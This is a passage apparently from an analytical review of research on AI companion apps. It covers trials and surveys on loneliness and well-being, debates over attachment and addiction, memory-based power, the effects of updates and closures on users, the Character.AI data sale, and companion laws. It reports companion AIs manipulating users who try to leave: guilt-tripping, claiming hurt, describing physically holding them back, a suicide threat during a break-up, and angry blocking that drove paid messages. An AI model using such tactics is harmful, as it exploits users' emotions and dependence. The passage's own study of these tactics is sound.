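The trials had largely similar results for health and loneliness. A few weeks of assigned conversation neither helped nor harmed people much on average, whether the AI was warm, cold or a dedicated companion. Participants in the ChatGPT trial were slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also socialised less. The trial had no comparison group that used no AI, so either change could have had other causes.

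All three trials involved very little use compared with that of people who have a companion. The required conversations totalled about two to three and a half hours, whereas the women Feng and colleagues interviewed had kept up their relationships for months or years. Trial participants had also joined a paid study with a known end date, so they may react quite differently from people who chose a companion themselves, such as the Character.AI users surveyed about a year apart in *Living with AI Companions* (2026).

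Trials of this size are also poor at detecting rare harm. If a companion with millions of users made one person in 200 seriously dependent, that would be a serious public health problem. But the 78 people who finished the Replika condition would most likely include no such person, and the roughly 400 at each strength in the British trial would include about two, too few to noticeably change the average.

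## What surveys and studies of long-term users add

A person might install Character.AI because she has moved to a new city and wants company at night. Most trial participants did not have that need. A companion could help or harm her more than it did them, and a trial's average result would not show this. Surveys can reach people like her, including some who have used a companion for years.

But these people chose their companions, so any loneliness may have come first, or something like a divorce may have led to both the loneliness and the companion use. Distress does seem to lead people to AI. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for help with their mental health, compared with almost half of those in severe distress. Surveys of current users also leave out everyone who quit,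 whether they got bored or the companion upset them.

### Well-being among Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August. All had used Character.AI for more than a month, and half for more than a year. The researchers averaged six answers about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging into a well-being score. They also analysed 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 of the users.

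They looked for companionship use in three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence of companionship use | How common it was | Link with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| User's stated main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of users | −0.48 |
| User's own description of the relationship | 51.0% of users | −0.32 |
| Donated chats | 92.9% of donors had at least one such session | −0.27 per standard deviation |

The −0.48 and −0.32 are differences in points between companionship users and others of the same age, gender and relationship status who had used chatbots for as long and as intensively. Scores averaged a little under 5, so half a point is a noticeable gap. The association is in the same direction on all three measures, which makes it fairly convincing, but its size is less certain. When the researchers adjusted for how many friends and relatives people could confide in, instead of how intensively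 they used chatbots, the −0.48 shrank to −0.22.

Intensive use by itself was associated with higher well-being in the survey answers, but not in the smaller group who donated chats. The intensity score includes emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent, so people who are enthusiastic about most things may score high on both intensity and well-being.

The result that drew the most attention concerns self-disclosure, measured by how comfortable people were telling chatbots personal things. For someone whose main reason was companionship, the estimated difference from an equally open user with another main reason was:

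$$\text{difference in well-being} = -0.28 - 0.38\,d$$

Here $d$ is the person's disclosure score, in standard deviations above or below the average. At average disclosure, the companionship user scores 0.28 points lower. At one standard deviation above average, the gap grows to 0.66 points. At one standard deviation below, the companionship user scores 0.10 points higher.

This pattern appeared only when the researchers used people's stated main reason for using the chatbot, which was companionship for about 133 of them. With users' own descriptions, the effect of disclosure was much weaker and could easily have been due to chance. In the donated chats, emotional distress was a topic in 61% of the conversations with the most disclosure, and suicidal thoughts in 18%. People with these problems would probably report lower well-being whether or not telling a chatbot about them did any harm.

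Zhang and colleagues say that their survey can't establish cause. It measured well-being only once, so it can't show that anyone became lonelier. Some of the publicity still suggested a causal effect, including the title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Stanford (2026) also quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

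The study also didn't find that using chatbots for companionship was worse for isolated people. Those with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and were more willing to disclose. They also had lower well-being, as isolated people generally do. But the link between companionship use and well-being was about the same whatever the size of someone's social circle, so companions didn't appear to make up for a lack of friends.

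### Following people for a year

If AI companionship lowers well-being, heavy users should later do worse than their initial well-being would predict. Much of the same team tested this in *Living with AI Companions*, which began with 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

After controlling for well-being at the start, the researchers found no significant direct link between how people initially used chatbots and their well-being a year later. The paper's claim that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being depends on an indirect path. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being. This path accounts for a difference of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. With the direct link included, the total is about 0.05 or 0.06, below the 0.10 the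 researchers set in their earlier paper as the smallest effect of interest.

The link between later use and lower well-being also comes from a single survey. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and the researchers suggest that chatbots displace that time. But they measured chatbot use, well-being and time with others at the same time, so a bad month could explain all three. They hadn't asked about time with others at the start, so they couldn't tell whether it had fallen. Heavy users were also less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but they can't know how those people would have answered.

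Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed a broader group. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. At least one survey was answered by 2,149 people, and 979 answered all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). At each survey, 26% to 30% had used chatbots for social purposes. Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these users probably had nothing like a relationship with an AI.

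Repeated surveys allow researchers to test both directions, and the answer depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness:

| Measure | Does loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Does chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| A broader scale of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

A single question picks up passing moods, so its answers could change with something else that also affects chatbot use. The broader scale is more stable, and a real effect might take longer than four months to appear on it. The results don't show which explanation is right. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as moving house or a breakup. These didn't predict more chatbot use, so they are less likely to be a common cause, but slowly worsening depression could still be one. The researchers call their analyses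 exploratory and urge caution.

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, although both could be true. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and also found mixed results. Students who felt supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers couldn't fit a model that separated changes within each student from lasting differences between students, so some of these links may only reflect what kind of student uses chatbots for support.

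### How quickly users take to a new companion

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked how people who already had an AI companion would respond to a new one. They surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, then invited some of those with chat records going back more than a month to try Study Bot, a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1 and instructed to be a companion, listen and keep its answers short. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks, and from the second week the software gave it each person's earlier conversations.

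At first, people rated Study Bot quite differently from their own companions, but the ratings began to converge from the third week. People's views of their own companions also predicted how they would see Study Bot. This suggests that users bring much of the relationship with them, as habits and expectations, and that a new product can quickly benefit from these.

Participants kept their own companions during the study, so it doesn't show that one companion can easily replace another. Only 84 of the 110 people who started were left in the fourth week. If those who disliked Study Bot were more likely to leave, the average ratings would have moved closer together without anyone changing their mind. Every version of Study Bot had memory, so the study also can't show whether remembering earlier chats contributed.

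The first survey shows how hard it is to separate the elements of companionship with questionnaires. Hwang and colleagues tested 840 possible paths from how people see a companion, through how they interact with it, to attachment or dependence. All were statistically significant except those involving one measure, the sentiment of what people disclosed. A likely reason so many were significant is that all the questions partly measure the same thing, such as general enthusiasm for the companion. Reversing the order of two steps made about half the paths non-significant, which gives the researchers' order some support. But people answered all the questions at once, so the survey can't show which feelings came first.

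### How concentrated emotional use is

Companies can study emotional use without limiting themselves to people who agree to answer a survey. As part of OpenAI's work with MIT, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million ChatGPT conversations. These cues were rare for most users, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI counted only attachment that seemed to come at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. This is much narrower than using chatbots for companionship, which 4% of American adults do, according to Pew.

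A trial of a thousand people would include very few cases of attachment this rare. The true number may be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because a classifier can only detect what people type, and someone who has stopped seeing her friends may never mention it to ChatGPT.

Emotional use is far more common on a service built around characters. Zhang and colleagues found that people sought emotional or social support in 80% of the donated Character.AI sessions and engaged in romantic or intimate role-play in 68%. The rates across Character.AI as a whole are probably lower, because donors were more willing to disclose than other participants and chose which chats to share. Some of the romance was part of a story, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the user felt attached to the character.

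### Reports of comfort and reports of harm

Many users say companions help them, but these reports have much the same weaknesses as reports of harm. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika. In the survey, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from Replika. Some described it as therapeutic.

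The survey can't show whether Replika comforts lonely people or leaves them lonely, because it can't show how lonely the same students would have been without it. It also probably missed students who found Replika useless and stopped using it. In the British trial, people felt slightly better after talking to a warm AI but showed no lasting improvement, which suggests that the comfort can be real but brief.

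Reports of dependence need the same care. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. That figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined "light". *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those with better relationships showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited participants from social media groups about companion chatbots, where the most committed users are likely to gather.

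The same person can also report both benefits and harms. When Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users how chatbots had affected them, many described emotional support and better moods, but users also described excessive use, emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people. A user may accurately report both that her companion helps her get through the evening and that she has stopped calling her sister. A single well-being score that averaged these effects would hide both.

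### Attachment, addiction or habit

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds, partly because they use the same words for different things. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to that figure when distressed, uses the relationship as a secure base for exploring the world, and is distressed by separation. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) instead defines its subject as an emotional bond that the AI does not return. Under that definition, a user can be attached to a companion that doesn't do everything a parent or partner does.

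Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues applied the stricter definition in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan reports that they examined twelve studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none established true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People could form meaningful bonds, but their involvement varied widely and didn't follow a single path from affection to disorder. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress, which covers only one of the four functions and so doesn't establish attachment by itself.

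The review is useful for correcting loose language about attachment, but it's weak evidence that attachment doesn't occur, because a study that didn't test whether users have a secure base can't show that they lack one. The review covers only work up to 2025, and the team doesn't claim it is exhaustive. The team lost the detailed logs of its original search, so others can't fully check what the review left out.

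Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents attachment as a way to explain deep bonds with chatbots. A companion that answers at three in the morning and remembers what the user was afraid of last week could plausibly serve as a safe haven, which supports using the word "attachment". That doesn't show whether it also gives her the confidence to go out and meet people, which probably matters more for her well-being.

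Addiction is a stronger claim, because it means that a person has lost control of the habit, lets it crowd out other parts of life, or continues despite real harm. Frequent use or relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* warns against applying the label to intensive or habitual use. At least four scales already measure "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance use. Hwang and colleagues adapted their dependence questions from a scale for Facebook addiction, and one asks whether people spend a lot of time thinking about their companion or chatting with it. This can mislead, because someone in a happy new relationship would say yes about their partner.

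Other researchers think the addiction label fits some users. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries and described addiction to escapist role-play, to "pseudosocial" companions and to endless searches for knowledge. These accounts are worth taking seriously because people can know that they have lost control of something, but they can't show how common the problem is or whether the writers would meet clinical criteria. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, and suggest it might in rare cases contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. Their paper is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, so it gives a reason to investigate the risk but doesn't measure it.

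Distress at losing an AI companion isn't enough to show that a user was addicted to it. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens users' grief and anger after Replika removed erotic role-play to withdrawal, but accepts that this may not be clinically diagnosable. People also grieve for friends and pets, and that grief isn't usually called withdrawal. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of the competing definitions, notes that no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots exists.

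For some long-term users, talking to a chatbot may be more of a habit than a bond. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who had used chatbots more intensively were more likely to still be using them a year later, with about twice the odds for each standard deviation of intensity. Neither using them mainly for companionship nor being willing to disclose made a significant difference. However, the intensity score also included feelings of connection, so it doesn't measure habit alone.

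Hours of use alone can't show whether someone is addicted to a companion or dependent on it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in managing emotions. Suppose two people each talk to a companion for an hour every night. One readily skips it when a friend visits. The other has tried and failed several times to cut down and now turns visitors away. Only the second shows the loss of control and the harm that would justify calling the use an addiction. A third person might turn nobody away but still be devastated if the companion disappeared. She may not be addicted, but she depends on whoever decides whether it stays available.

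## Who holds the power in the relationship

For most companions, a company makes that decision. The user talks only to the agent, so it's easy to think of the relationship as having two parties when it has three. Their positions are very different:

| | User | Agent | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it remembers** | What she can recall, and any copies she has kept | What the software puts in the prompt | Usually the chat logs as well as the stored memories |
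| **What it needs** | Comfort, company or this particular partner | Nothing that anyone has shown to depend on her return | Income from its users as a group |
| **What it can change** | What she says, some settings and some memories | Its replies and, in some products, its own notes | The model, the memory, the character, the price and the rules |
| **Whether it can end the relationship** | Yes, sometimes at an emotional cost | No, though a character can act out a break-up | Yes, for everyone at once |

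The agent controls very little, even though it is one side of the conversation. Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). That includes exchanges a character can no longer recall.

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that A has power over B to the extent that B depends on something A controls and can't easily get it elsewhere. By that measure, a user with a two-year history on a single app is in a weak position.

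### How memory could become power

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's idea to the shared past. They define memory power asymmetry as an imbalance in which one side of a relationship is much better at recording, keeping, finding and combining its history, and can use that history selectively in ways the other side can't. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

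1. In human relationships, both people forget. Old quarrels and embarrassments fade, so people find it easier to forgive and to change, and neither can use every detail of the past against the other.
2. AI systems keep records by default, and someone has to build forgetting in.
3. The side with the AI therefore has a far better record of a history in which both took part.
4. That side can choose which episodes to bring up and how to describe them, while the other side has no comparable record to check them against.
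5. This gives it power even if it never abuses the record, because a user who knows that everything is on file may hold things back or come to rely on the file.

A companion agent's user was there for every conversation and supplied most of the information herself. This differs from the usual case of one party knowing more than the other, such as a car dealer who may know about a fault that the buyer never heard of.

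Suppose that in March, after a quarrel, a user tells her companion that she no longer trusts her boyfriend. By November the couple are engaged, and she has half forgotten the quarrel. Dorri and Zwick describe memory along four dimensions, and on each of them the company's record may be better than hers:

- **Persistence** is how long and how reliably a memory lasts. The record from March is intact.
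- **Accuracy** is how closely it matches what happened. The log has her exact words.
- **Accessibility** is how easily the system can find it. A search for the boyfriend's name is enough.
- **Integration** is how far the system links memories across time and subjects. It may connect the quarrel with her poor sleep that month and an earlier complaint about her father.

The paper describes four ways a companion's record of a user can give it power over them. One is strategic memory deployment, which means choosing which memory to bring up in order to influence a decision. For example, the companion might bring up a memory from March just after a user says she'll be spending her evenings with her fiancé.

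Narrative control means that the system's version of the past becomes the accepted one. If an end-of-year summary describes a user as someone who struggles to trust people, she has only a vague memory to dispute it with.

The dependence becomes more one-sided as users leave more of the remembering to the companion. They find it harder to manage without the software's memory, although it works without theirs, and switching to another product would mean starting again.

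Vulnerability accumulation is the gradual build-up, in a companion agent's memory, of information about what a user fears and when they are easiest to influence. Anyone who obtains the agent's record of the user can use this information.

The same abilities can help the user. In one of the paper's examples, an AI financial adviser reminds a user that she regretted her impulsive January purchases last year. She may well be grateful, but the reminder also makes the software the authority on what she said.

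Dorri and Zwick argue that mutual forgetting protects people, but their evidence is indirect. They cite research showing that forgetting can be useful, for example because it clears away details that interfere with a person's current goals. That research concerns people's own memories and doesn't show that a companion with perfect recall would harm anyone. Many human couples also have years of text messages, which don't fade, but each partner has a copy. This suggests that equal access may matter more than forgetting, a possibility Dorri and Zwick allow for by accepting mutual control over memory as an alternative.

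### Three objections

Users can keep their own records, as Dorri and Zwick acknowledge among the limitations of their paper. A user's saved transcript lasts as long as the company's and is just as accurate, but it is harder to use. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who appears in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend in two years. At 250 words a minute, she would need about 47 hours to read them all.

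She could have another AI system search the transcript, which would remove much of the disadvantage. But a second company would have a copy unless that system ran on her own computer. A transcript also leaves out anything the first company's software inferred about her, and having one doesn't let her keep the agent running.

Companions forget and misremember, which is a good objection to the idea of a partner that never forgets. The companion Lita lost most of its observations about its users, and models in the OP-Bench tests often confirmed memories that didn't exist. The paper treats the AI and the firm behind it largely as one party, which obscures the difference between an unreliable agent and a company with complete logs.

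An unreliable agent can still have narrative control if the user trusts its version of events over her own, but errors she notices will probably weaken that trust.

Some people want a companion with a better memory than their own. An older person who loses track of names and dates may feel more independent with a companion that remembers them. Dorri and Zwick predict that well-being rises as an AI's memory advantage goes from low to moderate, then falls once the system keeps years of records across many areas of life.

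They expect the turning point to come sooner for people who worry about privacy and later for people who trust the provider, but they don't say where it lies, so almost any result could fit their prediction.

The paper's predictions about transparency are more specific but also untested. One is that people will see a system as fairer and trust it more if they can see its memories, understand why it uses them and challenge them, "even when underlying memory asymmetry remains high". If so, a memory page could make users more comfortable without reducing the company's advantage. Audits have already found such pages incomplete.

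The paper suggests an experiment in which an assistant keeps conversations for either 30 days or two years, with or without a memory page. Measuring both people's trust and their actual control over the record would show whether trust rises with control.

### Users who feel they must look after the agent

Some users who depend on a companion AI for comfort also feel a duty to comfort it. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues described this in a 2024 study of Replika users whose emotional dependence had harmed their mental health. Users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, and that they had to attend to them.

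*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* gives recent examples from interviews with 16 people who began romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and from chat excerpts that 13 of them shared. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him. He kept asking whether she meant it or was only using him, and she "kept swearing" that she meant it.

Another participant mentioned that he was tired of studying. His companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the companion's feelings.

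According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, companions engage people's urge to give care as well as their need to receive it. If a companion seems distressed when a user wants to leave, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who appears to need her.

The usual explanations for why companions might displace human contact are that they satisfy people's wish for company or spare them the unpredictability of others. The caregiving account adds that people give the companion some of the care they would otherwise give to friends and family. The paper suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially vulnerable, as may adolescents.

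Researchers could test two predictions. Raising people's attachment to a companion AI should make its displays of distress more effective at keeping them in the conversation. People who feel more responsible for the AI should also tend to lose more human contact, even after researchers control for how much comfort they seek from it.

Looking after something isn't harmful in itself, and many people enjoy it. But while a dog benefits from being walked, when a user spends an extra evening reassuring an AI companion, the only party sure to gain is the company, if it makes money from that time.

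### What companions say when users leave

Some apps put this kind of pressure on users when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation.

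Tactics to keep the user from leaving appeared in 59% of replies to goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The widely quoted average of 37% covers these five apps and excludes the sixth, Flourish, which never used such tactics. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something still to tell, and describing the character as physically holding the user back.

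These conversations were new and very short, so the apps needed no long-term memory to manipulate people in this way. The figures don't show how much of it the companies intended. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a possessive character may be behaving as its creator wanted. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), shows that a companion can say goodbye without pressure. But one app isn't enough to show that the other five behave differently because of their business models.

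De Freitas and colleagues also found that users said goodbye in only about 12% to 23% of conversations in three other chatbot datasets. If those rates held on the five apps, a user would get one of these replies about once every 12 to 23 conversations. Heavy users would probably get them more often, because farewells were more common in longer conversations.

To measure the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a ready-made goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes:

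| The chatbot's reply | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

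All five manipulative replies made conversations longer, but even the most effective added less than a minute and a half. The promise of one more thing kept people talking by making them curious. Anger also led people to write more, often to tell the chatbot off. Enjoyment explained none of the extra conversation.

Guilt explained none of the effect either, and the plea in which the chatbot said it existed only for the user kept people chatting for the shortest time. This is evidence against the caregiving account, at least for a chatbot people have just met. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter after a single conversation, and someone who has talked to the same companion every day for a year may react differently.

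Many people were polite to the chatbot while trying to leave the conversation. Of 250 conversations in which participants wrote back, they said again that they were leaving in about three-quarters and replied courteously in 43%. One person offered to return after eight in the evening, just after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm.

These tactics can also lose a company customers. In a further experiment, they made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effect.

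### Leaving for good

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* offers some interview evidence about ending a relationship with an AI companion, which is much harder than ending a conversation. One woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but their farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged back in several years later, the companion told her how much it had missed her.

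Another woman's companion called her an idiot and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat scared her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. The companion was a user-made version of a book character with a mental illness, which may explain the threat, but the platform did not block it.

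A third woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her after an argument. She then had to win him back, which quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more.

The paper calls such features relationship-based deceptive patterns. It defines them as interface designs that exploit people's urge to form and keep relationships, so that people act in the product's interest rather than their own. The term also covers older and milder tricks, such as an on-screen character that urges a child to tap a button.

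"Deceptive" implies a plan, and interviews with users can't establish one. A model trained on human writing can produce a jealous quarrel even if nobody designed the quarrel to sell messages. But the company did decide to limit free messages, and it could decide not to count those sent during a staged break-up.

The researchers approached some participants because of their public posts about their experiences, and saw only the excerpts that participants chose to share, so the study can't show how often companions behave like this. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so some people do leave. The paper recommends that companions accept a break-up gracefully, which seems technically easy, judging by Flourish's replies.

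### Grief after an update

A company can also change a companion that someone is still using. In February 2023, Replika's maker Luka removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors, and adults in other countries lost it too. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the models behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a Harvard-led study of both events. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also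 mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

Those words aren't diagnoses, and people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably more involved with it than most users. A survey by the same team, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, helps distinguish grief from ordinary annoyance. Replika users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing other favourite products, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology. A pet was the only loss they expected to mourn more.

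Both updates changed how the chatbot behaved, and that alone made some users feel they had lost someone. Keeping the memories would therefore not always preserve the relationship. A woman whose companion still knows her dog's name may feel that she is talking to a stranger who knows details of her life.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it withdrew GPT-4o, a warmer model that many ChatGPT users wanted back. OpenAI restored it within days, but only for paying users, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protest therefore gave those users about six more months with it. OpenAI also had a fair reason to make its models less flattering, because sycophancy can make advice worse. But users may have no say in a change even when it benefits them.

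### Companion closures in China

Governments can overrule both companies and users. On 15 July 2026, the day that new Chinese rules on companion services took effect, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen dropped their companion features, and Tencent closed a service too. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), Qwen's companions disappeared at once, while Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before deleting them permanently on 15 October. The rules may have forced the companies to act, but they still had some choice over how much time users got.

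Li Linlin never got to say goodbye to her AI boyfriend, and she cried for days. Other users tried to rebuild their partners by uploading old chats to different apps, ABC News reports. Many of those who moved to Maoxiang doubted that its characters would be the ones they knew, because it runs on separate servers from the app they had left.

A user surnamed Chen had made a Doubao agent modelled on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Her case could be used to argue for the closures, because she said the chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past when she had hoped to move on.

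But after the closure, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for another copy of her ex elsewhere. Neither felt the same, and she told Sixth Tone that she would pay to have the original back. Her experience suggests that dependence may continue after the agent is removed, though one person's case can't show what closures do in general.

Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, wants platforms to give users time to mourn and ways to save their memories and move their characters. Each would give users some control over how a relationship ends, even when they can't prevent the ending.

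### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, whose assets include its users' conversations, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it is seeking to sell or license all or nearly all of those assets, free of existing claims to the fullest extent the law allows.

In November, 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says that the sale covers chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company links each chat to a profile, an IP address and, for users it has flagged, a risk score. Some chats discuss self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Dorri and Zwick warn about this kind of accumulated record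 of vulnerabilities, which can pass to a new owner without any further action by the user.

Under the terms that the attorneys general challenged, the buyer could have disregarded Character.AI's privacy policy, refused requests to delete data, and resold the data. In that policy, Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a chatbot posing as a therapist, which told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Only the company could keep that promise, however warmly and convincingly the chatbot could make it.

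For a while, users couldn't find out who might own their conversations. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed the day before Character.AI selected it. A judge required the company to reveal who was behind the $10 million bid, and it named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

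The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the same bidder won the auction with an offer of more than $32 million. That is about $1.50 for each US account, and the price also covers the brand, the apps and the AI models. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.

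Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, and that user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. For someone attached to a character, this is much better than what happened to Qwen's users. But the transfer also gives her private chats to an owner she didn't choose. If she deletes her account to prevent that, she loses the character.

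Users under 18 don't have that choice. The company had already ended their open-ended chats in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*), and their accounts and data will not go to the buyer. That protects them from a new owner, but in its announcement the company did not say what will happen to the records it keeps.

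## What laws require of companion products

The new American laws on companions give Character.AI's users little say over its sale, because they mostly regulate how a chatbot behaves rather than what happens to its records. China's companion rules and European data protection law regulate records more. The laws also differ considerably in which products they cover.

### Which products the rules cover

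New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. All three features, including memory, are required, so a product that never asked how its user felt might not be covered. The definition also excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, which could exempt some of the general chatbots that people use for company.

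California's governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. Because the test is what a chatbot can do, the law is more likely than New York's to apply to a product like ChatGPT. A second California law, SB 1119, followed on 10 September 2026. It adds a chapter on children's safety and amends SB 243's section on notices and the crisis protocol, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026).

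New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a much broader law on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. A chatbot for customer service or technical help is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. The law protects minors and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. According to its text, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny, in *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead, but could not reconcile that date with the bill.

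China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text. Work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they do this too. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to foreign providers (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

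The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data whether or not a product is a companion.

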